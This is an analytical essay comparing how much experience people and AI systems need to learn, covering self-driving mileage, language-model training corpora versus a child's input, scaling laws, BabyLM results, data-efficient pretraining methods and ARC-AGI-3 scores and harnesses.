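Tesla reached 10 billion miles in May, but its Robotaxi service had driven only 1 million unsupervised miles by early September, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026). Waymo had driven more than 270 times as far without a driver. Its cars use laser sensors, radar and detailed maps as well as cameras, and the company uses simulation heavily. Differences in caution and regulation may also explain some of the gap, but billions of road miles don't guarantee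 that a system can drive alone.

The ratios in the table also compare different levels of skill. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers in the five metropolitan areas it analysed, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. This is the company's own analysis, but it covers a lot of driving. A teenager with 50 hours of practice is a worse driver than average, so some of Waymo's extra experience may have produced extra skill.

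### Does a childhood count as driving practice?

According to the LessWrong post that Byrnes was answering, learning to drive takes more than 30 hours, because a teenager has already spent almost two decades learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. Driving lessons only adapt those abilities to a car.

Patel replies that even with about 16 years of physical experience included, the teenager has needed at least three to four orders of magnitude (1,000 to 10,000 times) less data than Waymo's and Tesla's systems.

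The mileage figures only partly support Patel's claim. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours. Tesla's supervised driving is about 3,600 times as much, which is within his range, but Waymo's driverless miles are only about 100 times as much. Waymo also reports tens of billions of simulated miles, though its wording doesn't make clear whether this is a total or a weekly figure. Twenty billion miles would be about 7,000 times the teenager's waking hours, which would bring Waymo into the range. But none of these totals shows how much experience the companies' systems needed, which is what Patel's claim is about.

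Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of lessons with all of Waymo's data is unfair. But suppose a developer gave a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in varied virtual worlds, along with videos and books, and then 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. Byrnes says no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have used it, because this would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

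The post's author answers that a major obstacle is fitting a large enough network on a car's computer. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving, but it would need over 1,000 times as much memory as Tesla's current hardware has. He accepts that learning the way a person does would also require a few ideas that are still missing, especially for training a world model whose knowledge carries over to new tasks.

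This reply concedes quite a lot, because two years of non-stop driving is about 17,500 hours, or 350 to 880 times a learner's practice. Even two years at a typical driver's 450 hours a year would be 18 to 45 times as much. The size of a car's computer also can't explain why nobody has demonstrated Byrnes's experiment in a simulator, where the network could run in a data centre. Developers can sometimes transfer a large network's skill to a smaller one, too. Waymo already trains "student" models from larger "teacher" models to make better use of the computers in its cars, although a small student might lose some of the teacher's ability to handle unfamiliar situations.

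Byrnes's argument also has a gap, because the fact that nobody has done something doesn't prove that nobody could, especially if it required an enormous network and years of simulated childhood. He rejects cost and size as explanations but doesn't give his reasons in the exchange. The driving comparison is good evidence that current systems need more driving practice than people do, but without an experiment it can't show how much of the difference comes from the learning algorithm.

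Another of Patel's examples at least rules out the machine's body as the explanation. A person can learn to operate a humanoid robot or robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't taught AI systems to do complex, open-ended tasks with the same kind of machine. The operator still brings a lifetime of experience, so this example doesn't settle how much childhood contributes either.

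### Practice that runs at normal speed

Unlike a simulated game, a car on a real road can't run faster than real time, so the only way to get more experience in a day is to put more cars on the road. Sina Auto reports that Tesla's cars were driving about 29 million supervised miles a day by late April 2026. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 110 years of driving a day, almost half of OpenAI Five's rate, or the equivalent of about 40,000 cars driving day and night.

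OpenAI could get more games by renting more processors, but Tesla had to build and sell cars to get more driving. Teslarati gives Tesla's total for supervised self-driving as roughly 6 million miles in 2021 and 4.25 billion in 2025. Waymo, which has a much smaller fleet, has reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, it would take about 48 years to cover 10 billion miles. A learning method that needs a hundred times less practice would reduce OpenAI's computing costs. If Waymo had to learn everything on the road, the same method could shorten its training by decades.

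Simulation avoids much of this delay, but traffic is harder to simulate than a block in a robot's hand. Waymo found that replaying recorded traffic wasn't enough, because the other cars don't respond when the simulated one brakes or swerves. Its newer simulations model those responses, which also makes reinforcement learning possible. They can repeat rare events on demand, such as a car cutting across three lanes. The results are useful only if the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

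Some problems appear only when a system is in use. Second Thoughts describes Waymo cars that gathered in a parking lot at night and honked at one another incessantly. A simulator could easily reproduce the honking, but only after engineers learned that parking many of the cars together would cause it.

Road tests would take time even if the system learned perfectly in simulation. Tesla's safety page, as Sina Auto reports it, gives the average American driver one major collision every 660,000 miles. If collisions happen independently at that rate, the chance of avoiding one is:

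chance of no major collision = e^(−miles ÷ 660,000)

A fleet no safer than the average driver would therefore have about a 22% chance of completing a million miles without a major collision. Bringing that chance below 5% would take about 2 million miles, and testing for rarer crashes, such as fatal ones, would take far more. Strictly speaking, any software update that substantially changes how the cars drive restarts the mileage count.

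## Language models: reading compared with a childhood

A teenager's childhood complicates any count of driving practice, but for language, childhood itself counts as practice, because people learn to speak and read from what they hear and see while growing up. A language model learns from a corpus, an enormous collection of text, by predicting each token from the ones before it. The model gets far more experience than the child when experience is measured in words, but the child may get more when it is measured in bytes.

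### Counting words

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the LessWrong post that Byrnes was answering, puts a 12-year-old's experience at about 100 million words. BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a child gets, uses the same figure for age 13. This round number is generous, because research on children under four suggests that they hear a few million words a year from adults, which would come to only tens of millions by age 12.

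Patel's estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI* is higher. He assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, which gives about 200 million tokens by adulthood.

For comparison, the LessWrong post lists 15 trillion tokens for the open model Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. The table converts the largest of these to years using an assumed 1.3 tokens per word, which makes 40 trillion tokens about 31 trillion words.

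| Assumed pace | 100 million words | 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reading non-stop at 300 words a minute | 8 months | 195,000 years |
| Reading at 300 words a minute, 2,500 hours a year | 2.2 years | 680,000 years |
| Taking in 2,000 words an hour, 16 hours a day | 8.6 years | 2.6 million years |

The ratio between the columns is about 300,000 at every pace. The LessWrong post calls the difference "roughly four orders of magnitude", or 10,000 times, although its figures give more than 100,000. Patel calls it "close to a million fold", but his figures of 200 million tokens for a person and 40 trillion for a model give a ratio of 200,000. A ratio close to a million would require a corpus of nearly 200 trillion tokens.

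These are not strictly experience ratios, because the person and the model don't end up with the same skill. A model trained on tens of trillions of tokens can answer questions about law, medicine and programming in dozens of languages, which no individual can. It would need less text to match one ordinary adult, though nobody knows how much less, so the ratio of 200,000 probably overstates the difference in learning ability.

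### Counting bytes

The comparison also leaves out nearly everything a child sees. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated the amount of visual data in slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and 16,000 waking hours, which gives about 1,150 terabytes by age four. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, is 20 terabytes, so by this count the four-year-old has received about 57 times as much data as a model trained on that corpus.

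The LessWrong post revises several of these inputs. Measurements of guinea-pig retinas suggest that a human optic nerve fibre carries about 10 bits a second, not 10 bytes, so LeCun's rate was eight times too high. Because the two eyes see mostly the same scene, the post counts the second eye as adding only 20%, which brings the total to about 12 million bits a second. Corpora have also grown, from LeCun's 10 trillion tokens to as many as 40 trillion.

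| Count | Visual data | Text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's figures, to age 4 | 1,150 TB | 20 TB | 57 |
| Revised figures, to age 4 | 86 TB | 80 TB | 1.1 |
| Revised figures, to age 12 | 300 TB | 80 TB | 4 |
| The same, with the text compressed | 300 TB | 20 TB | 15 |

The four-year-old's lead almost disappears. The 12-year-old still leads by a factor of 4 if text is measured by the storage it takes up, or 15 if it is measured by the information it contains. The post's preferred figure is 15, which assumes that a typical token carries only about four bits of information. But that figure compares compressed text with vision that is only partly compressed. The retina removes some repetition, but the eyes of a child sitting in one room still send the brain much the same picture for hours. Fully compressing the visual data too would lower the ratio, by an amount that nobody has measured.

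Counting sensory experience in tokens reverses the result. Patel allows tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for everything a person senses before adulthood. 100 billion tokens is 1/400 of a 40-trillion-token corpus. Spread over 18 years of waking life, those 100 billion tokens come to about 260 a second. Each represents roughly 45,000 bits from the retina, whereas a text token takes up 16 bits.

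The LessWrong post claims that the child's stream would match or exceed the largest corpora in tokens as well, but its calculation is in bits and doesn't support that. To reach 40 trillion tokens by age 12, a child would need to take in 200,000 tokens every waking second. The child is therefore either several times ahead of the model or hundreds of times behind it, depending on how finely one divides what the child sees.

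### What blind and deaf people show

Patel replies more directly to the argument from vision. Blind people and deaf people miss much of this sensory data but have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so Patel argues that the data cannot be what makes people intelligent. Byrnes makes the same point about people who are both deaf and blind, and adds that a fair comparison would also count the images used to train AI models.

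The strength of this argument depends on how much sensory data remains without sight. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision supplies more than 99% of sensory data. If so, a blind child receives at most about 3 terabytes by age 12, far less than the text corpus by either measure. The LessWrong post gives a different guess, that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of the body's position might together supply as much data as vision, which would make the argument much weaker.

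Patel also says that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. He doesn't say how he would count signs. Sign languages are full languages, so a child who grows up among fluent signers may not get much less language than a hearing child. A deaf child whose family cannot sign may get far less, but that child's language development may also suffer.

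Blind people show that intelligence doesn't require hundreds of terabytes of visual data. Sensory experience could still be important, since a blind child handles objects, moves around and perceives the results of other people's actions through touch and sound. According to the LessWrong post, children learn much of what a word means before they learn the word, whereas a model trained only on text has to infer the meaning from the words around it. A fairly small amount of physical experience might be enough to give people this advantage.

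### How much could evolution have supplied?

Evolution may also explain the difference, if people are born with the results of a training run that lasted hundreds of millions of years. The LessWrong post's best evidence for built-in or early knowledge is an experiment in which people were far slower at a game when its visual cues were hidden, but this can't separate what people inherit from what they learn in childhood.

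Patel objects that the genome is too small to contain a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but it is about 0.75 gigabytes, because it has about 3 billion letters and each of the four possible letters can be stored in two bits. A model with 5 trillion parameters, his rough figure for today's largest, takes up 10,000 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. That is about 13,000 times the size of the genome, and most of the genome does not describe the brain.

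What evolution could have passed on is a good way of learning. The LessWrong post considers two possibilities:

- **A better learning rule.** Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to find how each parameter contributed to it. The brain almost certainly does something else. But the alternatives that researchers have proposed for the brain generally work less well on computers, and a decade of attempts to improve on Adam, a standard training algorithm, has brought only moderate gains. The post concludes that the learning rule probably doesn't explain a difference of several orders of magnitude.
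- **Better rewards.** Hunger, pain, social approval and curiosity may direct a child's attention to useful experience. Agent57 used rewards for novelty and beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in the standard set, including some where ordinary agents rarely find any reward. It also needed more than 50 years of play, so its success is better evidence that curiosity helps with exploration than that it explains human efficiency. According to the post, Byrnes also doubts that rewards are a large factor.

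The size of the genome is a strong argument against inheriting knowledge as finished parameters. It is a weaker argument against inheriting assumptions, because a few good ones can greatly reduce the experience a learner needs. They did so for the game-playing agent EMPA, whose assumptions were a compact language for describing games.

### What a larger brain could explain

The human brain is also larger than any current model, if each synapse (a connection between brain cells) counts as one parameter. The LessWrong post uses figures of about 150 trillion synapses for the brain and a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a ratio of 15. Patel's figures of 100 trillion synapses and 5 trillion parameters give a ratio of 20.

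A synapse may not be equivalent to a parameter. One study found that imitating a single brain cell in detail required an artificial network of five to eight layers, which suggests that the brain is effectively larger than its synapse count. Byrnes has argued that much of this detail may serve no useful function. A physical model of a transistor has 22 parameters, although in a computer the transistor only switches on and off.

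Larger models do need less data to make equally good predictions. A 2022 DeepMind study, known as Chinchilla after the model it produced, expressed this as a scaling law:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results of many training runs.

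The law limits how far a larger model can make up for having less data. The calculation starts with a compute-optimal model, one whose parameter count and number of training tokens give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing.

1. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. At the best division, increasing N by 1% reduces the loss as much as increasing D by 1%. This means that α × (A ÷ N^α) = β × (B ÷ D^β).
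2. The loss from limited size is therefore β ÷ α times the loss from limited data. With the Chinchilla exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, it is 0.82 times as large.
3. With unlimited parameters, the loss from limited size falls to zero. The developer can then reduce the data until the loss from limited data has grown to 1 + β ÷ α, or 1.82, times its original value. At that point the total loss is the same as before.
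4. The loss from limited data is proportional to 1 ÷ D^β, so the amount of data falls by a factor of (1 + β ÷ α)^(1 ÷ β), which is about 8.5.

Patel rounds this to 10 and says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. That is mostly right. If both exponents were 0.35, the factor would be 7.2. With α at 0.34, the factor stays below e^(1 ÷ α), or 19, however small β is. A brain only 15 or 20 times larger than the model would save less than the limit and need about a quarter of the data.

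The result depends more on the starting model than on the formula's constants. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers now often train models on 2,000 tokens per parameter instead of Chinchilla's 20, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Suppose one of these models has a tenth of the parameters and ten times the data of a compute-optimal model. Its small size then accounts for much more of its loss. By the same formula, unlimited parameters would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 200, which is still only a thousandth of the factor of 200,000 in the word count.

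### What the scaling law leaves out

Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. That seems right if "curve" means this formula with these constants, which describe one family of networks trained in one way. A better algorithm could change any of the constants.

The formula also treats every token as new, so a second reading of a book counts the same as a new book. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) separates the number of different tokens from the number of passes over them, because a developer with limited text can still train on it repeatedly.

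Equal loss also doesn't mean equal ability. According to the LessWrong post, language models from 2022 were already better than people at predicting the next token. A person who has read far less than a model can reason better about a new problem and still be much worse at predicting text, so the law can't be used to calculate how much data a machine would need to match the person's reasoning.

Byrnes accepts that the explanation based on size "hangs together" but doesn't believe it. He points out that brains keep learning throughout life, that they plan using a model of the world, and that their local circuits don't resemble the layers of a language model. If he is right, making current models as large as a brain would reveal little about how a brain learns from less data.

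### Training on a child's share of text

The BabyLM competition tests more directly what a model can learn from as many words as a child gets. Its main track allows 100 million words and a smaller track allows 10 million. For a child who encounters 100 million words by age 12, 10 million is a little over a year's worth on average. Wilcox et al. (2025) report that models in the first competition learned robust rules of language from this much text, though not yet in ways a child plausibly could.

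The 2025 competition also limited repetition to the equivalent of ten passes over the text, since a child doesn't hear every sentence hundreds of times (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). Each score below is an average of results on language tasks and measures of how closely a model's behaviour resembles that of people. The organisers supplied the baselines, which included the previous year's winning method.

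| Track | Best entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | 39.0 | 43.5 |
| 10 million words | 42.3 | 37.4 |
| Feedback from a larger model | 37.6 | 37.3 |
| Text and images | 19.9 | 31.1 |

Progress was therefore uneven, and nobody beat the previous year's method on the main track. Results also varied by skill. On BLiMP, which asks a model to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair, some entries did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. On GLUE, a set of tests that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another, they still fell short of people. The amount of text a child gets seems to be nearly enough for a machine to learn some kinds of grammar, but it is not enough for broader understanding, at least with current methods.

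The track with feedback tested a common explanation for human efficiency. One reader of the LessWrong post argued that people learn from their own mistakes and look for information they lack, while a language model mostly reads whatever text it receives. In the winning entry, a small model completed stories and learned from a larger model's scores for their coherence, readability and creativity. It barely beat the baseline, and Charpentier and colleagues say this kind of interaction is not yet as effective as training on ordinary text.

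Adding images didn't help either, but the image track received only one entry, and the supplied image data may have limited the results. Captioned pictures are a poor substitute for a child's experience, so this result is weak evidence about whether the senses matter. Another popular idea, presenting easy text before hard text as a school would, has brought little improvement over several years. The best entries usually changed the network or the training task instead.

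*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese to the 2026 competition. *Qwenfant* (2026), which was leading when it was submitted, scored 11 points above its baseline. A large language model summarised the English text and translated it into Dutch and Chinese. This makes good use of the word limit, but the limit doesn't count the text the large model was trained on. AlphaStar borrowed human experience in a similar way by imitating expert players.

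A model from *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) led the public rankings for the 10-million-word track on 8 September with 42.25 points. The best model from another team had 41.80. These scores are not comparable with those from 2025 because the tests have changed. Yang and colleagues had an AI system run the research. It found, among other things, that repeating a passage and restating it in different words taught a model to use context in different ways.

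Even the leading models learned very little about the physical world. The ten entries that Yang and colleagues compared scored between 36 and 41 on a test of everyday physical common sense, where guessing would score 37.5. They scored between 67 and 73 on grammar. But a child who has heard only 10 million words is still very young and would probably fail many of these tests too.

### Learning more from the same text

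BabyLM restricts repetition, but other researchers limit only the amount of text and train a model on it for as long as they like. Repetition alone soon stops helping. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work which found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, but that the benefit fell quickly after that.

Kim and colleagues looked for better ways to use the extra computing. They trained on 200 million tokens of web text, also Patel's figure for a person's language by adulthood. With standard methods, more passes over the text or more parameters eventually made the predictions worse, because the models memorised their training text. Kim and colleagues found two remedies.

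The first was much stronger weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. For the largest models, the best setting was 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily as the models grew.

The second remedy was an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are combined. A single network tends to rely on one of several useful patterns in the text, and networks with different random starting points may learn different ones. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models predicted text better than Kim and colleagues estimated a single, infinitely large model would.

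| Method | Loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited models | 3.17 | 5.17 |

Data efficiency here means how many times more text standard training would need to reach the same loss. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) gives the formula for standard training, with D in billions of tokens:

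loss = 1.30 ÷ D^0.23 + 1.89

Setting the loss to 3.17 gives a D of about 1.07 billion tokens. That is 5.3 times the 200 million that Kim and colleagues used, close to their published ratio of 5.17.

The last two rows of the table are extrapolations, since nobody can train an infinite model. The best ensemble Kim and colleagues trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and was 3.75 times as data-efficient as standard training. When they trained a single 300-million-parameter model partly on text written by an ensemble of eight, it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

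Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further with less text, using Slowrun, a challenge that fixes the training text at 100 million tokens and allows almost unlimited computing. Their method saves many versions of a model during a long training run. It repeatedly raises the learning rate to push the model away from its current solution, then lowers it so that the model settles on a new one. Each version also learns from the predictions of the previous version. A final step chooses which versions to combine and how much weight to give each.

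After 960 passes in total, the combined model was about 12.9 times as data-efficient as Slowrun's reference method. It had processed 96 billion tokens, counting repeats, to learn as much as the reference would from about 1.3 billion new ones. Most of the gain came from established methods, since an ordinary ensemble had already reached about 10 times the reference's data efficiency with 256 passes. The new method averaged 66.0% on three question-answering tests, compared with 64.4% for the ordinary ensemble. Most of the team work at Q Labs, which runs Slowrun.

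The 12.9 and 5.17 are measured against different baselines and share some techniques, so multiplying them would be wrong. Multiplying either by the 8.5 from the scaling law would also count some savings twice, because these experiments already use models that are very large for the amount of text. If the full 12.9 carried over to a 40-trillion-token corpus, the model would still need about 3 trillion tokens, or 15,000 times as many as Patel's adult.

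It is uncertain whether the advantage would carry over to much larger datasets. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar gains at every size, so they expect it to persist. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found that using more computation in place of data helps less as models and corpora grow. It studied repetition and paraphrasing rather than ensembles, so the results don't directly conflict. Neither study tested anything close to a trillion tokens.

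The LessWrong post describes one experiment at that scale with synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, in which a model learns to write a new document from a related one, then produces extra training text from its own corpus. Models with 3 and 6 billion parameters trained this way on up to a trillion tokens. They gained up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought. This suggests that text contains a lot that ordinary training misses, though extracting it takes extra computing.

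Another method in the post reduced both the text and the computing needed for training. A model was first trained on 160 million tokens of patterns from simple grid simulations, each governed by a hidden rule. It then learned from real text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model without this earlier training. The patterns contained no language, so the benefit presumably came from learning to find and apply rules.

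### Learning after the first training

All of these experiments cover a model's first training, which starts from random parameters. A person who learns a programming language at 30 already knows how to read, reason and use a computer, so it is fairer to compare them with a trained model learning something new. The evidence on how quickly trained models do this is mixed.

A trained model can learn quickly from its context, the text it is given to work with. According to the LessWrong post, a leading model can often pick up a new notation from one example, use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its instructions once, and follow a project's conventions within a session. The post compares this to a child who already recognises animals and learns the word "zebra" from a single sighting. Both learn quickly because they did most of the learning earlier.

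Training a lasting skill into a model takes much more. Patel says each skill requires at least hundreds of human experts, who write example answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. A student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. Patel argues that evolution cannot explain this difference, because the model has already been pretrained, and an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

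This is Patel's best argument, because it compares a trained model with an educated person, but his numbers measure what companies buy rather than the minimum a model needs. A company that will use a skill in billions of sessions has little reason to find out whether 20 experts would be enough. The many attempts also resemble self-play, because the model generates them itself and developers can run them in parallel.

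Kim and colleagues found that ordinary methods for continuing a model's training can waste a lot of data. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters further on mathematical text, using 4 billion tokens from a collection of 73 billion, and averaged its scores over three mathematics tests.

| Training | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0 | 24.3 |
| Usual settings | 4 billion | 30.6 |
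| Smaller batches | 4 billion | 34.5 |
| Smaller batches and repeated passes | 4 billion | 35.8 |
| The same, with an ensemble of eight | 4 billion | 40.6 |
| Usual settings | 73 billion | 39.2 |

The ensemble did better than a model trained on the whole collection of 73 billion tokens, which Kim and colleagues describe as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. The ensemble takes eight times as much computation to run, and the other model might also have improved with smaller batches. Even so, developers could evidently save a good deal of data in later training with simple changes.

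A language model also needs more than a human lifetime's reading before it can learn from a single example in its context. The BabyLM organisers wanted to replace some of their tests with questions that a model could answer from instructions or examples, but found that 100 million words were too few for this ability to develop reliably. They cite earlier research in which the parts of a network that support it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 12 to 25 times Patel's estimate of the language a person encounters before adulthood.

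What a model learns from its context is also temporary. Reading an instruction manual affects the model's calculations while the manual is in context but doesn't change its parameters, so the model has to read the manual again in a new session. A person who learns to use a tool still knows something about it the next day. Training a model on the record of its own attempts is one way to make such learning last.

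## ARC-AGI-3: learning an unfamiliar game from first contact

The amount of text a language model has read is a poor measure of how quickly the trained model learns something new. The alternative is to count experience from the learner's first contact with a task. By this count, a person or machine that solves a new puzzle in 50 moves has used 50 moves of experience, regardless of what either did before. Atari's two-hour limit also applies to practice on a single game, but those agents usually start from random parameters. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, tests models that have already finished their training.

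### Skill that practice can buy

François Chollet set out the reasoning behind the test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), while working at Google. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes ARC-AGI-3. He argues that high skill at a task is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can "buy" skill by writing knowledge of the task into the program, as IBM did with its chess computer Deep Blue, or by supplying more training data.

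His example is a program that stores situations, each with a good response. When it meets a new situation, it looks up the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations it could play any video game well, but it would be no better at handling anything unfamiliar. Skill is better evidence of a general ability to learn in people, because nobody is born knowing chess and a person who plays it well must have that ability.

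Chollet uses OpenAI Five to illustrate the problem. He notes that despite its 45,000 years of play, it could handle only a small share of Dota's characters, and that ordinary players found ways to "reliably beat it" within days. "Reliably" is too strong for most of the 29 teams that beat it in the public test. They won 42 games between them, so at least 16 won only once.

He says less about StarCraft, but he lists DeepMind's work on it among the publicised contests that test skill at one game. He argues that beating people at Dota or StarCraft with unlimited data or engineering cannot show that a system generalises. This seems right, but the contests also don't show that a system can't generalise. A system that can learn quickly might still have practised for thousands of years because its developers could easily supply that much practice.

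### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill across a range of tasks. In outline, each task contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system starts with, and experience is what it receives while learning the task. Both are measured as information about the shortest program that solves the task to the required standard. Suppose that program is 1,000 bits long, but someone who already had the untrained system could describe it in 600. The system's priors supply the other 400 bits, a share of 0.4. Experience is the sum of how much further each step of practice could shorten the description. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that neither the starting system nor the best solution to the practice situations provides. It is zero if the practice solution also works in the test.

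Counting years of experience gives a different result from Chollet's measure, which excludes repetition that teaches the learner nothing new. If two learners each take 100 steps, but one masters the task in 10 and the other needs all 100, his measure counts 10 steps of experience for the first and 100 for the second. It also counts prior knowledge by its relevance to the task instead of its volume. Trillions of tokens of text would therefore add little to the priors for a game unlike anything in the text, but a great deal for a game that resembles thousands of examples in it.

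Nobody can calculate the shortest program for an arbitrary task, so the formula is a guide rather than a working test. For practical comparisons, Chollet recommends choosing systems with similar priors, fixing a skill level that all of them can reach, and finding which one needs the least experience to reach it. This amounts to an experience ratio between systems with similar prior knowledge.

### Games without instructions

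The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Twenty-five of the games are public, and *Schema* (2026), which tests a method for discovering the rules of such games, counts 183 levels in them. The other 110 games are private, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition.

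The designers tried to satisfy Chollet's condition by limiting what a player needs to know. They left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys, and avoided similarities to existing games. Players need only basic assumptions about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that move with a purpose.

To collect human baselines, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, with one attempt each, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means some people solved each one. A typical person might still fail several.

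### How the score compares actions

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them at no cost to its score. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The rule for each completed level is:

level score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)²

Without the square, this score would be the inverse of the experience ratio, with experience measured in actions since first contact. Squaring penalizes inefficiency more heavily, so a machine that needs 100 actions where people need 10 scores 1% instead of 10%. A machine that needs fewer actions than people can score a little over 100% on a level, and an unfinished level scores zero.

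The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. The table gives a worked example for an invented game with five levels.

| Level | Human actions | Machine actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 4 | 1.00 |
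| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 5 | 0.00 |

The last column adds up to 5.53 and the weights add up to 15, so the machine scores 36.9%. A further rule limits the score to the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15, but it doesn't change the result. On the four levels it finished, the machine used 155 actions to people's 100, a ratio of only 1.55. If it had also finished the fifth level in 50 actions, it would have scored 70.2%. The overall score mixes slow learning with failure to finish levels, so nobody can convert it into an experience ratio.

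Very low scores mostly reflect failure to complete levels. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. Any level a model completes therefore earns at least about 4%.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The best model at the March release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the best launch score as 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The baseline at launch was the second-best of the ten players. By April the foundation had switched to the near-median player, and had published revised scores. The near-median player uses more actions and is easier to match.

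| Date in 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The July results come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the September results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All the results are for private games.

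With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. It used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level, so its first-contact experience ratio was about 0.5. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected that machines might solve the games but would need to explore far more than people.

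The ratio of 0.5 makes the machine look somewhat better against people than it should. The foundation paid people a bonus for each game they solved, but nothing for saving actions, and asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes. That can make it sensible to try a move and see what happens instead of working out the result first. Astra's reasoning was also expensive. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if it covered the 55 private test games once. People cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

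### What the model remembers between moves

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what information the model retains between moves. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long records of play so the model can reuse earlier work.

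A player who forgets what an earlier move revealed may have to repeat it, which adds to the count of experience. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. That setting should leave little reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain presumably came from keeping a better record of the game.

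OpenAI had already raised the issue in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, which The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares with its official score of 7.8%. That would be nearly a fivefold increase rather than the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two scores may not cover the same games.

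Chollet replied that it is fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. In an early test that supports his distinction, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Its builders had worked from a small set of public games, and their strategies evidently did not work on every new one.

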